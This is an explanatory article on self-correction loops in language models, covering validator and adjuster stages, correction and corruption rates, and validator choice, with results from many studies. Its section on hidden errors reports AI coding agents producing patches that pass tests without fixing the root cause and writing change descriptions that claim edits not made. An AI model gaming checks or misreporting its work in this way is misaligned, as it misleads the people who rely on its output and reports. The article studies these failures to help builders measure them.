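# Self-correction loops in language models: when validator and adjuster stages fix errors, add them or hide them

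## What a validator-and-adjuster loop is

A self-correction loop checks and rewrites a language model's draft before anyone relies on it. One call to the model, the generator, writes the draft. A validator checks the draft and reports errors, and an adjuster rewrites the draft in response. Often a single model fills every role under different instructions, but the validator can also be another model or an ordinary program. Developers use these loops on program code, mathematical answers, research papers and data from the web. The simplest versions require only extra calls to the model, with no retraining.

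The idea is based on the assumption that errors are easier to spot than to avoid, which is sometimes true. But an adjuster can damage correct text, and a validator can stop reporting an error that is still there. Anyone building or judging a loop therefore needs to know whether it removes more errors than it adds, and whether the errors the validator no longer reports are gone from the text.

### One pass, step by step

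In an invented example, a company gives a model a spreadsheet and asks for a half-page summary of second-quarter sales. The draft lists $41,200 in the north, $36,500 in the south and $22,800 online, gives a total of $110,500, and mentions that new prices took effect on 28 March. The three sales figures and the date match the spreadsheet, but the total should be $100,500.

The validator receives the draft, usually along with the task and the spreadsheet, and reports that the total should be $100,500. The adjuster receives the draft and the report and returns a new version. This version has the right total, but it also moves the date the new prices take effect from March to 28 April, which nobody asked for. A model that rewrites a whole page has to reproduce every detail it should keep, and in a summary of April to June, an April date looks more plausible than a March one.

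The next step is the re-check, a validator pass over the text after the adjuster has changed it. If the re-check only checks whether the total equals the sum, the summary passes, but if it compares every figure and date with the spreadsheet, it catches the April date. A diff, which a program rather than a model computes by comparing the two versions, would also expose the date, because it would list two changes and the validator's report accounts for only one.

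The last step is acceptance, where the loop releases the text, sends it through again, restores an earlier version or stops without releasing it. *The AI Committee* (2025) describes such a loop for data from web pages. When the loop rejects an item, a model call uses the item, the reason for the rejection and the source text to produce a repair plan. A separate auditor then checks the repaired item, and the system permanently rejects whatever it cannot repair. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers, closes an issue only after a new final audit and keeps open every issue that the correction did not address.

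Suppose the sales loop runs the narrow re-check and accepts the summary. Its change log, a structured record of what it changed, where and why, has one accurate entry, for the corrected total. The summary still contains a hidden error, which is an error that remains after the loop has accepted the output or reported the error fixed.

### Self-Refine and the dispute it started

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential version of the loop. One model wrote a draft, wrote feedback on it, and rewrote it using the earlier drafts and feedback, for at most four rounds. The method used no training and no outside information. The paper reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft across seven tasks, with the OpenAI models GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6,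 and the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4's score on grade-school word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions reported no problems in 94% of cases. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source identified wrong answers.

They also examined 35 failures from the mathematics and code tasks by hand. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the model got the rewrite wrong after good feedback in only 6%. A much later experiment, in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), found a similar imbalance with reference values from outside the model. Repair succeeded for 80 to 97% of the wrong claims that the system flagged, but the share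 of wrong claims it flagged ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the kind of claim.

Within months, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the earlier results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They named the disputed setting intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no information beyond the task and its own draft. External feedback comes from outside the model, such as from test results, a calculator, a retrieved source or a person. In the intrinsic setting, accuracy on reasoning tasks mostly fell, with GPT-4 dropping from 95.5% to 91.5% on grade-school math problems after one round. They also showed that some earlier successes by other groups had relied on oracle labels, meaning that the experimenters used the known right answer to decide when to stop the loop. In real use, that answer isn't available.

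Huang and colleagues objected to the first prompt in Self-Refine. One task asked for text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt. The first draft then covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reached after correction. Running the correction step on these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. For that task at least, much of the apparent self-correction came from not clearly stating the requirement until the feedback step. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes models correct themselves in general tasks.

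All of this concerns older models, and newer ones have not settled the matter. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had thirteen recent models choose between designs for a computer system using an imperfect simulator, then review their choices with no new evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of reconsidering alone, because the models could use the review to open files they had skipped the first time.

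A single accuracy score would hide most of that, so *Correction and Corruption* (2026) and other papers separate two rates. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong outputs that are right after a pass, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right outputs that are wrong after it.

### The choices a builder makes

Self-Refine uses the same model as validator and adjuster and gives it no external feedback. Other designs can use a different model for each role, add external feedback, or do both.

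If the same model writes and validates, a misreading can pass through both stages. For example, a generator that takes "second quarter" to mean the calendar quarter, when the company's financial year starts in October, will probably make the same mistake when it validates. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) documents this problem in a training loop that checked a model's answers by running its programs. Running a program shows what the code does, but not whether the model misunderstood the specification, and in all 1,302 tasks the researchers audited, the misreading had already reached the code. A validator from another model family may help, but earlier studies cited in the paper found that different families also make correlated errors, so the benefit has to be measured for the errors in question.

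According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models flag a wrong claim more readily when the prompt presents it as someone else's work. The experiments used only 30 cases per setting, and the method requires that something has already located the suspect claim.

External feedback avoids much of this where it exists. In the sales example, a model that adds up the three figures again is doing intrinsic self-correction, while a program that adds them supplies external feedback. Huang and colleagues also count comments from another model as external, though a second model without tools brings no new evidence about the sales. The program can catch only a narrow range of errors, and would not have flagged the April date. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) attached an automatic checker to models while they reasoned. Among answers where the checker flagged something, accuracy rose by 6.0 to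 10.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy did not clearly change for the other answers, and the checker could not catch errors in prose.

The validator can report only a verdict, or it can also identify the error and its location. Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback with a generic request for improvement on a task that reverses the sentiment of a text. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For speeding up code, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so the benefit varies a great deal by task. Some reports are more detailed, such as those in *CyberCorrect* (2026), which give the type of error, the step where it occurs and a severity score. But a detailed report that confidently identifies the wrong sentence directs the adjuster to text that was fine. A false rejection, in which the validator rejects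 a correct output, can also lead the adjuster to introduce errors.

The adjuster can rewrite everything or edit locally. In CyberCorrect, if an error's severity is above 0.7, the model regenerates everything from the faulty step onward. Otherwise, it makes minimal edits. *RINI* (2026), which revises research proposals, permits at most four replacements. A program checks that each targeted passage occurs exactly once in the original and that the edits stay within set limits. If either check fails, the original is kept.

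A tight limit on edits would have protected the date in the sales summary, but it can also prevent necessary changes. If the draft had also said that online sales made up 21% of the total, correcting the total would change that share to 23%. An adjuster allowed to change only the total would leave the old percentage in place. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested such follow-on changes in structured records such as invoices and project schedules. Six models, given the record and the conversation behind it, made exactly the necessary changes in a single pass in 68.3 to 93.0% of cases. Missed edits were the most common failure, ahead of unnecessary ones.

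### Three ways an error can be hidden

An adjuster can clear a validator's error report without fixing the underlying error. The validator reported that the sales figures did not add up to the total. Raising online sales to $32,800 would make them add up, but it would leave the summary worse than before. Deleting the total would also clear the report.

Software repair provides the clearest evidence that this happens in practice. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that keep patching a security flaw until the known crash no longer occurs and the tests pass. Experts reviewed 153 passing patches from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and judged that 34 stopped the crash without fixing its cause. The most common type added a guard at the line where the program had crashed but did not stop the bad data from reaching it. In one case,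 Codex worked out the right check, which would have rejected a malformed audio file at the start, but then chose guards at the crash site instead. The experts agreed on about 81% of such judgments, so 34 is an estimate.

Prose shows the same pattern. *LLM-REVal* (2025) followed 22 papers that a language model wrote and then revised after a model reviewed them. After the revision, the reviewer no longer raised 174 issues that edits to the text could have resolved. Two human annotators agreed that the revision had improved on only 81 of them.

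*The adjuster adds an error and the re-check passes it.* The April date is an example. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), an analysis of failed program repairs, attributes about 24% of the failures to weak test suites, where the patch passed every test supplied but was still wrong. In one repair it describes, the model fixed one fault correctly but deleted an entire block of code that needed only a one-line change.

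*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) shows how much damage editing can do without a validator. The study gave models pairs of opposite instructions, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original document. After 20 such edits, three leading models of the time had lost on average a quarter of the content. Those edits are far heavier than correcting a total, so the figure is not an estimate of the loss from a small repair. But the errors were sparse and severe, and a quick re-check tends to miss errors of that kind.

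*The log records a fix that the text does not contain.* The entry reads "total corrected to $100,500", but the summary still gives $110,500. This is a phantom entry, a log entry for a change that nobody made. It is a different failure from an unlogged change like the April date. Coding agents produce both. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 proposed code changes with the agents' own descriptions of them and rated 1.7% as highly inconsistent. Among 432 descriptions they classified by hand as wholly or partly mismatched, 45.4% claimed changes that were not in the code and 22.0% left out significant ones.

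The 1.7% is probably too low, since the scoring method detected only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. By contrast, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions generally agree well with their edits. However, it relies on a similarity score for the whole description, which one false sentence in an otherwise accurate description would barely change.

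## Measuring one pass: errors corrected and errors introduced

The sales summary contains five details to check against the spreadsheet: three sales figures, a total and a date. The pass corrected the total but introduced an error in the date, so the draft and the revised version each have four correct details. An accuracy score would be 80% both times and would not show either change. An evaluator has to compare each detail before and after the pass to see both.

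### The paired count

The evaluator scores every item before and after the pass, using the same rule, and sorts the items into four groups. An item that goes from wrong to right is a correction, and one that goes from right to wrong is a corruption. The other two groups are items that stay right and items that stay wrong. The rule must give a yes or no answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, but it can accept many different outputs as right.

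For long text, it is better to score each claim or figure separately. If the sales summary is scored as a whole, it counts as wrong both before and after the pass, so the result shows neither change.

Both scores must also measure the output. If a pass ends with a validator's verdict and no rewrite, comparing the verdict with the draft's correctness gives the validator's false acceptance and false rejection rates. Fernando Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* distinguishes these rates from correction and corruption because no output has changed.

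Call the share of items that are right before the pass p0 and the share that are right afterwards p1. Write c for the correction rate and γ for the corruption rate. A share 1 − p0 of all items starts wrong, and the pass fixes a fraction c of them, which adds (1 − p0)c to the accuracy. A share p0 starts right, and the pass spoils a fraction γ of them, which takes away p0γ. So

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

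This equation is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any sample in which every item is scored before and after the pass. Zhang (2026) derives the same equation in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, using the names RecoveryRate and HarmRate. Liu and Meng reached it independently in work on repeated passes.

Suppose a pass runs over 1,000 items, of which 900 are right at the start, and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. If it corrupts 2% of the right ones, the four cells look like this:

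| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 882 | 18 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 91.2%. The loop introduced 18 of the 88 errors that remain. If the corruption rate is 4%, the pass makes the same 30 corrections but spoils 36 items, and accuracy falls to 89.4%. A developer who looks only at corrections would see no difference between the two cases.

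### Why a strong draft is harder to improve

The pass raises accuracy only if (1 − p0)c is larger than p0γ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p0 gives the break-even condition:

c > γ · p0/(1 − p0)

The multiplier p0/(1 − p0) is the number of right drafts for every wrong one. It is 3 when 75% of drafts are right and 19 when 95% are right. At 95%, a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if the pass corrects every error.

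The same loop can therefore help a weak generator and harm a strong one. The pass that corrects 30% of wrong drafts and corrupts 4% of right ones lowers accuracy when 90% of the drafts start out right. On 1,000 drafts of which 60% start out right, it would correct 120 and corrupt 24, raising accuracy to 69.6%.

Solving the condition for p0 shows that a pass with fixed rates stops improving accuracy when p0 reaches c/(c + γ). *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three hard question sets. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model works through questions that check its draft, corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which researches and then revises a draft, corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. The paper treats both pairs of rates as good results, which they are on hard questions. But if the rates stayed the same, Chain-of-Verification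 would start to lower accuracy once about 84% of drafts were right, and RARR once about 91% were.

The condition also gives corruptions and corrections equal weight. This often understates the harm of corruptions, for instance when a person has already approved the correct items. Zhang therefore adds a weight λ for each corruption, though his experiments only use λ = 1. In the example with 30 corrections and 18 corruptions, the gain disappears once a corruption counts about 1.7 times as much as a correction.

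Zhang's measurements show the effect of the starting accuracy clearly. He had 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, revise their own answers to reading, mathematics and causal-inference questions. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 230 of 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, on its first attempt. The second pass spoiled 44 of those, a corruption rate of 19.1%, but it also corrected 381, and accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus began with 1,220 right. Its pass spoiled just 2.5% of them, yet that came to 31 answers against 27 corrections, so accuracy dipped. (Nearly half of Phi's first attempts ran into a limit on the length of their reasoning, so these figures may not apply to the model with more room.)

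*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, shows a similar pattern within a single test. Across five models, self-correction spoiled 342 answers and improved 233. The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones, where there were fewer right answers to spoil. False rejection was the main cause for 69.6% of the spoiled answers.

A weak draft does not guarantee a gain, however, because the rates can change with item difficulty. In one of Reitich's tests, a model chose between two candidate answers to each GSM8K problem. The longest problems, with six or more sentences, had the lowest initial accuracy, 53.7%, and were the only group whose accuracy fell, to 51.5%. This finding is tentative because that group had only 134 problems and Reitich chose to group the problems by sentence count after trying six ways to divide them.

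### What accuracy before and after leaves open

Many papers report only accuracy before and after a pass. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round. Reitich worked out from these totals that the round must have introduced eight more errors than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it corrected between 0 and 9 errors and introduced between 8 and 17.

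The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%. A builder would want to know the actual correction rate. If GPT-4 corrected nothing and spoiled eight right answers, it could not find or fix its own mistakes. If it corrected all nine wrong answers and spoiled 17 right ones, it could fix its mistakes, but the loop needed a way to protect right answers.

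In the oracle version of the same experiment, which left right answers alone, GPT-4 finished with 195 of 200 correct. No right answer could be spoiled, so the gain of four must be exactly four corrections. Fixing γ at zero removes the negative term from the equation, so the score cannot fall however badly the model revises. We cannot infer from this result how many corrections GPT-4 made without the oracle, because the oracle version allowed up to two rounds and also selected which answers to retry.

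The difference was far larger for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it, so the oracle result would have misled anyone who planned a product around it. For accuracy to fall that far, the pass must have changed at least about half of the right answers to wrong ones.

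More recent models often do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells for five of them. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without spoiling any right answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100%, so even a model with high starting accuracy can improve when its corruption rate is zero.

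The same paper reports a less encouraging gain on difficult multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, a change that was not statistically significant. Of all questions, 11.0% went from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Because only 11.0% were right at the start, the pass lost 77% of the initially correct answers, which looks more like a new round of guessing than like correction. Stav and colleagues give each cell as a share of all questions, so a reader has to do the division to get c and γ.

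Totals can also hide damage to ordinary text. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested self-correction of speech transcripts. Without access to the audio, the corrector changed 12.8 to 31.9% of error-free drafts, depending on the collection of recordings, compared with 1.0 to 2.6% when it had the audio. On the natural recordings, the overall word error rate did not reflect these changes. The percentages for those recordings are rough, because few drafts were free of errors and some of the changes affected only spelling or punctuation.

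### How the rates depend on the setup

It is tempting to treat c and γ as properties of a model, something to look up before building a loop. Reitich's experiments are the best evidence against this. In the main one, a model solved 500 generated arithmetic problems alone and then solved them again with another model's worked solution in the prompt. The prompt did not ask for a critique of that solution. Reitich ran the experiment in both directions with two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral:

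| | Right alone | Right with the other model's solution | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) |
| Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |

Both rates changed when the models swapped roles. After seeing the weaker model's work, Llama changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones. It had originally got only 81 wrong, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every error. Mistral gained more than 50 points after seeing Llama's answers, but Llama alone already scored 83.8%, and adding the Mistral call raised that by only 1.4 points.

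Measured rates can still help in deciding whether to run a pass. Reitich estimated them on two batches of problems and used them to predict the results on a third. For Llama with Mistral's solutions, the estimates predicted a loss at every difficulty level, and skipping the pass avoided an average drop of 20 points.

The predictions were less reliable when the mix of problems changed. For Mistral with Llama's solutions, a single pair of rates predicted the final accuracy to within 0.8 points on average when the new batch had the same mix. When Reitich reweighted the batch to a single level of difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8 points. A team that measures its loop on easy documents and then runs it on hard ones can expect similar prediction errors.

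*Extra context.* Reitich also tested program repair on 960 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Llama 3.2 wrote a program for each task, and 357 passed their tests. Llama then revised those 357 programs, although nothing needed fixing. With only the task and its own program in the prompt, it broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included a helper text written by Mistral, it broke 100 (28.0%), an increase of 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 24.9). Of the 357 programs, 83 failed only with the helper text and 11 failed only without it.

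This experiment measured only corruption, because every program started out passing. The helper might have corrected some of the other 603 programs. To outweigh the 72 extra corruptions, it would have needed at least 73 extra corrections among them, or about 12%. Nobody knows whether it would have managed that, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding another model's notes to a prompt is harmless.

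In a smaller test, much of a model's apparent skill at judging drafts was a preference for the first option listed. Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Llama's first answer served as the draft, so picking a different one counted as a revision. With the draft listed first, Qwen kept 92.6% of the right drafts and 40.4% of the wrong ones. When Reitich shuffled the same four answers, Qwen kept 28.4% of the right drafts and 26.9% of the wrong ones, and it still chose whichever answer came first 67.5% of the time.

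The reported rates work out to 13 corrections and 2 corruptions in the standard order, and 18 corrections and 12 corruptions after shuffling. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems that could easily be chance. This net change combines opposite effects in two groups of problems. Shuffling raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3% in the 28 cases where the draft was wrong and the list contained a right answer. It lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3% in the 81 cases where the answers differed but none improved on the draft.

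Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased the number of errors introduced more than the number corrected.

Reitich tested only a few open-weight models, mostly on arithmetic and word problems, and the order test was small. Commercial models may have quite different rates. The count also shows which answers changed but not why. Whatever the particular numbers, a builder who changes the model, prompt or supplied context has reason to measure again, because the new pass has unknown rates.

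### Where the count can mislead

A scoring program usually marks a reply as wrong if it can't find an answer in it. If the first reply runs out of space before stating the answer and the second gives the right one, the program counts a correction, even if the model had the right answer all along. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found in *The Calibration Floor* that such cases accounted for most of the apparent effect of self-correction where unreadable answers were common.

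One of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gain was only 0.8 points among questions with a readable answer both times. That restriction might leave out some real corrections, so they also forced a readable answer from the reasoning the model had already written. The gain was then 5.3 points. The true effect is uncertain, but it is much smaller than 14.5 points.

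The same fault can make a pass look harmful. With prompts that often let replies run out of space, Qwen3.5-2B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K after revision. With better prompts and more space, it lost 1.7. On MMLU, the same model went from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 8.0. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with small models, and their check on two much larger ones was incomplete, so the size of the problem for leading models is unclear. In any case, it takes little work to record unreadable answers separately before and after the pass and to calculate c and γ a second time without them.

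A scoring rule that is too strict does less harm if it is equally strict before and after revision. When Chen and colleagues replaced their grader for harder mathematics with one that recognised equivalent formulas, the grades of 92 of 326 answers from one model changed from wrong to right, but the measured effect of revision on readable answers stayed the same.

Equal accuracy before and after a pass can mean that corrections and new errors cancelled out, or that the loop never revised anything. Zhang found no revisions with OLMo-3-7B, which had 533 right answers both before and after. The program replaced an answer only if the model's output explicitly requested a change. It kept 869 answers because the output contained an instruction to keep them, and another 432 by default.

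A miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another, so it stays in the wrong-to-wrong cell and has no effect on c, γ or accuracy. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, for example, a corrector swapped one wrong drug name for another. *MatSciBench* reports that 56.1% of the answers that stayed wrong were repeated and 28.1% were different wrong answers. An evaluator can distinguish repeated answers from miscorrections by comparing the outputs as well as their scores.

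A model that answers the same questions twice, with no review in between, will often correct some answers and introduce errors in others. The four cells therefore do not show that the review caused the corrections. Testing that requires a control in which the model makes an independent second attempt with the same amount of computation, and the evaluator fills in the same four cells. Hwang and colleagues did not run this control, so some of the corrections they counted may have occurred without the review.

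When researchers have compared methods using the same number of responses, the simpler one has sometimes been more accurate. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 review and debate one another's answers to GSM8K problems, which gave 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. Taking the most common answer from nine independent attempts gave 88.2%.

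## Choosing the validator

A validator either accepts a draft or rejects it and sends it to the adjuster. Its recall is the share of wrong drafts it rejects, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct drafts it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a validator that rejects every draft has a recall of 100% but gives the adjuster no useful information.

If the adjuster changes only rejected drafts, the correction rate from the paired count is the validator's recall multiplied by the share of rejected wrong drafts that the adjuster fixes. Similarly, the corruption rate is the false rejection rate multiplied by the share of rejected correct drafts that the adjuster makes wrong.

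Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 drafts are right. A validator with 85% recall and a 35% false rejection rate rejects 85 wrong drafts and 315 right ones, so its precision, the share of its rejections that are correct, is 21%. A validator with 56% recall and a 2% false rejection rate misses many more errors, but it rejects 56 wrong drafts and only 18 right ones, so its precision is 76%.

A validator can also reject a wrong draft for the wrong reason. If the total in the sales summary is wrong but the validator flags the northern sales figure instead, the rejection still counts towards its recall. So an evaluator needs to check whether the validator located the actual error.

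### One generator with three validators

The recall and false rejection rates in that example come from an experiment in Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three validators each judged all 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a validator rejected a solution, Gemini received the solution and the critique, and revised once. A program, rather than a model, graded the answers.

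The three validators were Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b (a mid-sized model from a different family), and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| Validator | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini (same model) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
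| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini caught the most errors in its own work, but its six-point gain could easily be chance (p = 0.146). The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.0005). Only 15% of Gemini's rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for gpt-oss-20b. Llama's reviews roughly doubled token use and changed no answers.

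Self-review is riskier than it looks from the three spoiled answers. Gemini rejected 18 right answers, but in 15 of those cases its revision repeated the answer. Tanveer calls this tendency to leave an answer alone revision inertia. In the other three cases Gemini followed the critique, and all three answers became wrong. If it had followed all 18 mistaken critiques with the same result, it would have finished with 43 right answers, nine fewer than with no review.

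A low corruption rate can come from an adjuster that doesn't act on the validator's mistaken reports. If a builder replaced that adjuster with one that follows reports more often, accuracy could fall with the same validator. Builders can detect this risk in advance by counting the correct answers the validator rejects separately from those the adjuster then makes wrong.

The critiques were often convincing. Gemini rejected the correct answer of 38 to a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, because a formula it did not justify gave 42. Llama praised a wrong solution step by step and endorsed its final answer of 6, when the correct answer was 133. Tanveer chose these examples for clarity, so they don't show how common such reviews are.

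The experiment was limited to one generator, one round of revision and 100 problems, and the final scores with Gemini and gpt-oss-20b as validators do not differ significantly (p = 0.238). The validators saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have rejected sound work because they could not see its early steps. Llama's behaviour also depended on the prompt, since a longer one had produced mostly empty reviews.

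Tanveer also counted 16 unreadable reviews from gpt-oss-20b as acceptances, which can only lower the model's measured recall and false rejection rate. Even if all 16 were reviews of correct answers, the model falsely rejected one of the remaining 36 correct answers, or 2.8%, so the contrast with Gemini's 35% probably holds. The experiment cannot show why gpt-oss-20b did better, because it differed from Gemini in both family and ability, and Tanveer tested only one model of each kind.

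### Finding an error and fixing it

An earlier study traced the difficulty to finding errors instead. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Each solution was labelled with its first mistaken step, if it had one. People labelled the solutions for four of the five tasks, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five models then tried to identify the same step, and the best, GPT-4, succeeded in 52.9% of cases.

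Tyen and colleagues tested correction separately and found that PaLM 2 could often fix a mistake when given its true location. The model rewrote the mistaken step and continued from there. On the shuffled-objects task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the rewriting started from a random step. On word sorting, the figures were 23.5% and 11.8%.

Even when the model was given the true location of an error, revision could turn a right answer wrong, because some right answers rested on flawed reasoning. On the shuffled-objects task, rewriting the flawed step made three of the 45 right answers wrong, a rate of 6.7% that is rough because the sample is small. Using the rates at which revision fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones, Tyen and colleagues calculated that it would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

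They also simulated less reliable validators. For most tasks, corrections outweighed corruptions once the validator located mistakes with about 60 to 70% accuracy. A small model they trained to find mistakes beat the untrained PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was 37.7%.

In their comparison of prompts, asking about each step separately found more mistakes than asking about the whole solution at once, but it also raised more false alarms on solutions with no mistakes. This matters for any validator that checks a draft piece by piece, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces. If a validator wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag something in 46% of sound 20-step solutions.

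Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection, location and correction separately on 500 harder grade-school problems. All three models were already old, and Li tested only the solutions that were wrong:

| Model | Errors detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
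| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Claude corrected almost three times as many solutions as it had identified as wrong. It apparently solved some problems correctly on a fresh attempt without recognising an error. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors but corrected about the same share as Claude. Since Li did not test detection on correct solutions, that 82% may partly reflect a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they are right.

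Li concludes that hints about where the error was hurt every model, though DeepSeek corrected three more solutions with them. The models produced the hints, so some were presumably wrong. This fits Tyen and colleagues' finding that true error locations helped far more than random ones.

Tanveer presents Gemini's self-review as the reverse of Tyen and colleagues' earlier finding, because Gemini detected most errors but repaired few. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Tyen and colleagues required a model to identify the exact step containing the error and to leave sound solutions alone. Tanveer's recall measure counts any rejection of a wrong answer as a detection, regardless of whether the critique is correct. Gemini also rejected a third of right answers, so it was still bad at telling right from wrong. It may have repaired few errors partly because its critiques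 pointed to the wrong place, but Tanveer's counts do not show whether they did.

The tasks and models also differ. A missing word in a sorted list is easy to spot, but finding a false step in an olympiad solution may take as much skill as solving the problem. Measuring separately how well a new loop detects, locates and repairs errors will show which of these steps needs work.

### A validator from another model family

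In the largest comparison of model validators, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models as solvers and validators on nine sets of problems. Models judging their own answers, or answers from another model in the same family, tended to accept wrong ones. This bias was stronger in models that were better at solving the problems. Validators from a different family than the solver gave the largest gains, and the gains shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike.

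One explanation is that strong models already check their work as they write it, which leaves few errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from two older model families.

Tanveer's Gemini, by contrast, rejected too much. The difference could come from the models, the wording of the prompt or the truncated solutions. Whatever the cause, a builder can't assume a self-validator will be too lenient or too strict.

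Lu and colleagues also studied a loop in which the solver starts again after each rejection without seeing a critique. For this they propose a measure called verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy without a validator. It predicted the results of actual resampling well across 144 pairs of models.

Applying that measure to Tanveer's counts changes the ranking. Of the 41 answers that Gemini accepted, 34 were right, or 83%. Of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b accepted, 51 were right, or 71%. On these figures, Gemini would be the better validator for a loop that resamples, although gpt-oss-20b was better for one that revises. The 16 unreadable reviews could reverse the order again. In general, though, the ranking can depend on the type of loop because a false rejection leads to another attempt in resampling, while in revision it gives the adjuster a reason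 to change something correct.

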